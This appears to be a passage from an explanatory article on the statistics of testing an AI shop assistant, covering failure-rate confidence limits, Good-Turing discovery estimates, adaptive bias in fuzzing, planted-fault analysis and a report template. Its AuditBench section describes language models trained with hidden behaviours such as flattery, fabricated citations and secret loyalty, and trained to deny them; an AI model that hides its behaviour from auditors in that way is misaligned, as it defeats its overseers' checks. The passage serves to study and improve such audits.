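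The exact version is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* applies to harmful outputs. Software often reports the two-sided interval, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n, or 0.12% here. The lower limit is zero whenever the test finds no failures, so the result is compatible with an assistant that never fails. If the oracle detects only 90% of failures, the one-sided upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.11%.

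*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to eight sets of harmful test prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench 59.4% of the time, and all 313 in StrongREJECT 73.1% of the time. The largest of the eight sets, with 2,100 prompts, is still too small to reduce that chance below 5%. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1% at the same 5% threshold. These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test set, which may have little in common with what users send.

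The shop's two-stage design included 1,600 randomly chosen customer questions. If none gets a wrong answer, the limit is 0.19%.

### Why mutants don't count as random draws

The rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate if 10,000 mutants all passed. But mutants of the same seed tend to pass or fail together. If the campaign made ten mutants from each of 1,000 seeds, and all ten always had the same result, there would be only 1,000 independent results and the limit would be 0.3%. The limit would also apply to customer questions only if the mutants resembled them. If 5% of customer questions are in Spanish and the assistant gets 2% of those wrong, these failures make up 0.1% of all questions. A campaign that mutates only English prompts would never find them.

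Repeating a greedy run adds almost no evidence. A tester who runs 100 random customer questions 30 times each and finds no failures has 3,000 clean answers but only 100 independent results, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%. That limit applies only to greedy answers.

The rule of three also assumes that the failure probability stays constant, whereas coverage guidance is meant to raise it. In the "ba" example, a crash is impossible until the fuzzer adds "bo" to its corpus, so even a million clean tries before then would give no evidence about later tries. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) similarly notes that model outputs are not always independent, for example when an attacker keeps modifying a prompt.

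### Estimating what the search has yet to find

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology. An ecologist who has caught 10,000 insects wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet in the collection. For a fuzzer, each input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program. The probability that the next input shows something new is the *discovery probability*. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

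U = f₁/n

Here n is the number of inputs and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. Suppose the shop groups its assistant's answers into classes, and after 10,000 mutants, 12 classes contain exactly one answer each. The chance that the next mutant produces an answer in a new class is about 12/10,000, or 0.0012.

The reason is that the tester can check whether each of the 10,000 answers would have been new if it had come last. Twelve would have been, because each is the only answer in its class.

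Böhme ran AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred once, which gave an estimated probability of 0.000007 that the next input would find a new path. After 24 hours the estimate was 0.0000008, or one new path in about 1.3 million inputs. AFL's display showed that the last new path had appeared 18 minutes earlier at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds earlier at the 24-hour mark. New paths seemed to be getting more common when they had become about ten times rarer, because the display showed only the time since the latest discovery, and a single recent discovery can be luck.

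#### From new behaviour to failures

If every failure counts as a new class, the chance that the next input reveals the first failure can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new class. Böhme ensured this by defining a species as a path together with whether the program crashed. The shop can do the same by classifying each answer by both its group and whether the oracle marked it wrong, so that the first wrong answer counts as new even if its wording resembles a correct one. The estimate doesn't cover failures that the oracle misses.

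Most new classes are not failures. For example, the reply about refunding the person who paid for the kettle was new and correct. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, compared the estimates with the rate at which fuzzing without coverage guidance found new bugs in four programs. Good–Turing was too high by an average factor of about 120 to 3,600, depending on the program. Lee and Böhme's improved estimator was still too high by a factor of about 40 to 350.

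For independent inputs, the rule of three can give a much lower limit on the failure rate than Good–Turing does. After 10,000 inputs with no failures, it would give a limit of 0.0003, while Good–Turing gives 0.0012. But Good–Turing also shows whether the campaign is still finding new behaviour, which a count of zero failures can't do.

The figure of 0.0012 is also an estimate, not a limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit for independent draws that holds with probability 1 − δ:

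U ≤ f₁/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n)

For the shop's 12 classes and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.052, more than 40 times the estimate. Reducing the added margin to 0.001 would take about 25 million inputs. The formula also requires the tester to choose n in advance. If the tester instead checks the estimate 100 times and stops when it looks low enough, the margin must be wider, which raises the limit to about 0.074.

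#### How the choice of classes affects the estimate

If the shop groups its answers more coarsely, ten of the 12 single-answer classes might merge into larger ones, leaving two. The estimate would then drop from 0.0012 to 0.0002 without any change in the assistant. A tester should therefore set the grouping rule before the campaign.

Coverage of neurons or concepts causes a different problem, because one prompt can cover many new units at once. Lee and Böhme describe a hypothetical program whose 100th run enters a long, rarely used section. The number of code blocks seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so Good–Turing gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Their estimator instead counts the runs that contain at least one such block. There are three, which gives an estimate of 0.03. Under RACC, a single question about data protection covered 276 pairs of concepts. If no other prompt covered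 those pairs, they should together count as one discovery.

### What adaptive bias does to the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that the next input comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. A coverage-guided fuzzer changes that distribution each time it keeps a new seed, an effect known as *adaptive bias*.

Suppose the fuzzer adds the kettle prompt after 9,900 tests, and its next 100 mutants all come from that prompt. They produce five of the campaign's 12 single-answer classes. The estimated chance that the next input produces a new class is 12/10,000, or 0.0012, for the whole campaign, but 5/100, or 0.05, for the kettle mutants. The overall estimate is lower because it includes thousands of earlier tests on other seeds. If the fuzzer now spends half its tests on kettle mutants, the chance of a new class on the next input is about 0.025, roughly 20 times the overall estimate.

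After ten minutes of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo in one of Böhme's own experiments, a related formula predicted that statement coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3%, which Böhme attributes to AFL's adaptive sampling. He still judged the estimators reasonably accurate across six programs. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided campaigns, and that an engineer who relies on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

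Two kinds of correction to the Good–Turing estimate have been proposed. The Reset estimator counts single occurrences only since the fuzzer added its last seed, or its last few seeds. The Mean Local estimator calculates a separate Good–Turing estimate for each seed and averages them, weighted by how likely the fuzzer is to choose each seed next. Lee and Böhme tested both on eight programs, along with a version of Mean Local that counts runs instead of code blocks.

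| Estimator | Average error in a guided campaign |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | about 70 times too high |
| Mean Local, counting runs | about 33 times too high |

These factors are averages on a logarithmic scale. Mean Local is too high partly because seeds the fuzzer hasn't mutated yet get a high default value (1 in the paper's formula, 0.5 in its discussion). A tester deciding whether to stop will waste computing time if the estimate is too high and be falsely reassured if it is too low.

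These estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its seeds with its mutators. If the shop's mutators never produce Spanish text, the discovery probability can fall almost to zero while every failure on Spanish inputs remains undiscovered.

### Each new failure costs more than the last

A tester who distrusts a clean result may want to run the campaign for longer. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied what that achieves, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. Finding the same bugs in half the time took twice as many machines. But each equal increase in the number of bugs found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines again. Böhme and Falk simulated the larger numbers of machines by dividing the times they had recorded, which assumes that machines can share discoveries without overhead.

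Some failures are far rarer than others. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 inputs takes about 1,000 tries to find, and one that occurs once in a million takes about a million. The fuzzer finds the common ones early, and each later one tends to be several times rarer. Suppose a campaign finds one more kind of failure each time its length doubles. Finding five more kinds than a 10,000-prompt campaign would then take 320,000 prompts. At five seconds per answer, the longer campaign would run for about 18 days instead of 14 hours.

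Running a clean campaign for another 10% of its length therefore adds very little. Customers may also ask the assistant far more questions than the shop can test. Ten million customer questions are a thousand times as many as the prompts in a 10,000-prompt campaign, or about ten doublings. If each doubling still revealed about one new kind of failure, customers would run into about ten kinds that the campaign had missed. Böhme and Falk studied only ordinary software, so the rate for a language model could be quite different.

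### Planting failures to test the search

A tester can use planted failures to check a single campaign as well as to compare fuzzers. Software testers call this method *mutation analysis*. They mutate the program rather than its inputs, making many copies with one small fault in each, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and see which faults their tests detect.

*Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that deliberately planting faults and counting those a campaign misses gives the best estimate of the defects that remain after fuzzing. The argument depends on the *coupling effect*, the hypothesis that tests able to detect small faults will also detect most larger ones. This count can rank two campaigns by how much they probably missed, but it doesn't give the number of real defects.

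Planting a small number of failures gives only a rough estimate of the campaign's detection rate. If the shop trains ten errors into copies of its assistant and the campaign finds eight, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 44% to 97%. Even if the campaign finds all ten, the tester can conclude only that the rate is at least 74%. Both estimates assume that the people who choose the seeds and mutators don't know what the errors are.

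The detection rate determines how much a clean result should change the owners' minds. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the assistant contains a particular fault. If the campaign detects such faults 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 17%. If it detects them 35% of the time, the chance falls only to 39%.

#### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted failures in language models on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, fabricated citations or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit its behaviour.

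The searcher was an agent built on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, not a fuzzer. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged one of the guesses correct. Each combination of model and tools got 16 runs.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read the model's activations helped less, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. These results somewhat favour varied prompts over access to the model's internals, although Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test coverage criteria.

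The results also depended on which behaviour the researchers had planted. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, the figures were 37 and 41. A tester who had planted only one of these behaviours would have reached the wrong conclusion about which method was better.

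#### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

The way researchers plant a failure affects how easy it is to find. With the best tool, the agent identified more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. The same tool helped much less on models that had learned from conversations, and that benefit largely disappeared under the stricter training against confession. Nobody knows which kind of planted failure is more like one that arises by accident, so a detection rate measured on either kind may not apply to accidental failures.

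Planted failures may be unusually easy to find if training makes them appear in many contexts, or unusually hard if they depend on an exact phrase that no customer would use. The shop can cover a range of difficulty by planting some failures that depend on a common word like "Christmas", others that need two conditions at once, and a few that occur in only 5% of sampled answers. It should report the detection rate for each group, because an overall average would depend on how many easy failures it had planted.

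The shop can also check its campaign against natural failures in old versions of the assistant. If customers reported six refund errors last year, the shop can run the campaign on the version from that time and count how many of the six the campaign finds. The seeds must not include those customers' messages. This sample is biased too, because it contains only errors that someone noticed.

### What a report of no failures should include

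"We ran 10,000 tests and found no failures" could describe 10,000 random customer questions or 10,000 repeats of the same greedy run. Readers need at least the following details to tell what the result means:

- **Target:** the model version, standing instructions, tools, decoding settings and dates, and whether the settings match what customers get.
- **Inputs:** the source and number of seeds, the mutators, the number of distinct valid prompts, and the languages and conversation lengths they covered.
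- **Answers:** how many answers each prompt got, and whether they were greedy or sampled.
- **Oracle:** what counted as a failure, the share of known failures the oracle detects, and how many answers it could not judge.
- **Stopping rule:** when the tester planned to stop, and whether the campaign followed the plan. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when coverage grows by fewer than ten branches in 15 minutes.
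- **Earlier failures:** any failures that the developers fixed before the clean run. Passing the same prompts after a fix is weaker evidence than passing new ones.
- **Discovery:** the coverage criterion, the rule for grouping answers, and how many new classes appeared in each part of the campaign.
- **Planted failures:** how many there were, how the tester made them, and which ones the campaign missed.

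An estimate of how often the model fails on customers' questions should come only from a random sample of those questions, and should be reported with the sample size and confidence limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that laboratories already have everything they need to report confidence limits.

The shop's report might then read: "We sampled one answer to each of 1,600 customer questions chosen at random from September's chats and found no wrong refund period. The failure rate for questions like these is below 0.19% with 95% confidence. We also ran 10,000 English mutants of 50 seeds once each at temperature zero and found no failures. The last 1,000 mutants produced two new kinds of answer. The same campaign found seven of the ten errors we planted in copies of the assistant, but missed all three that required two conditions at once. We did not test other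 languages or conversations longer than five messages."
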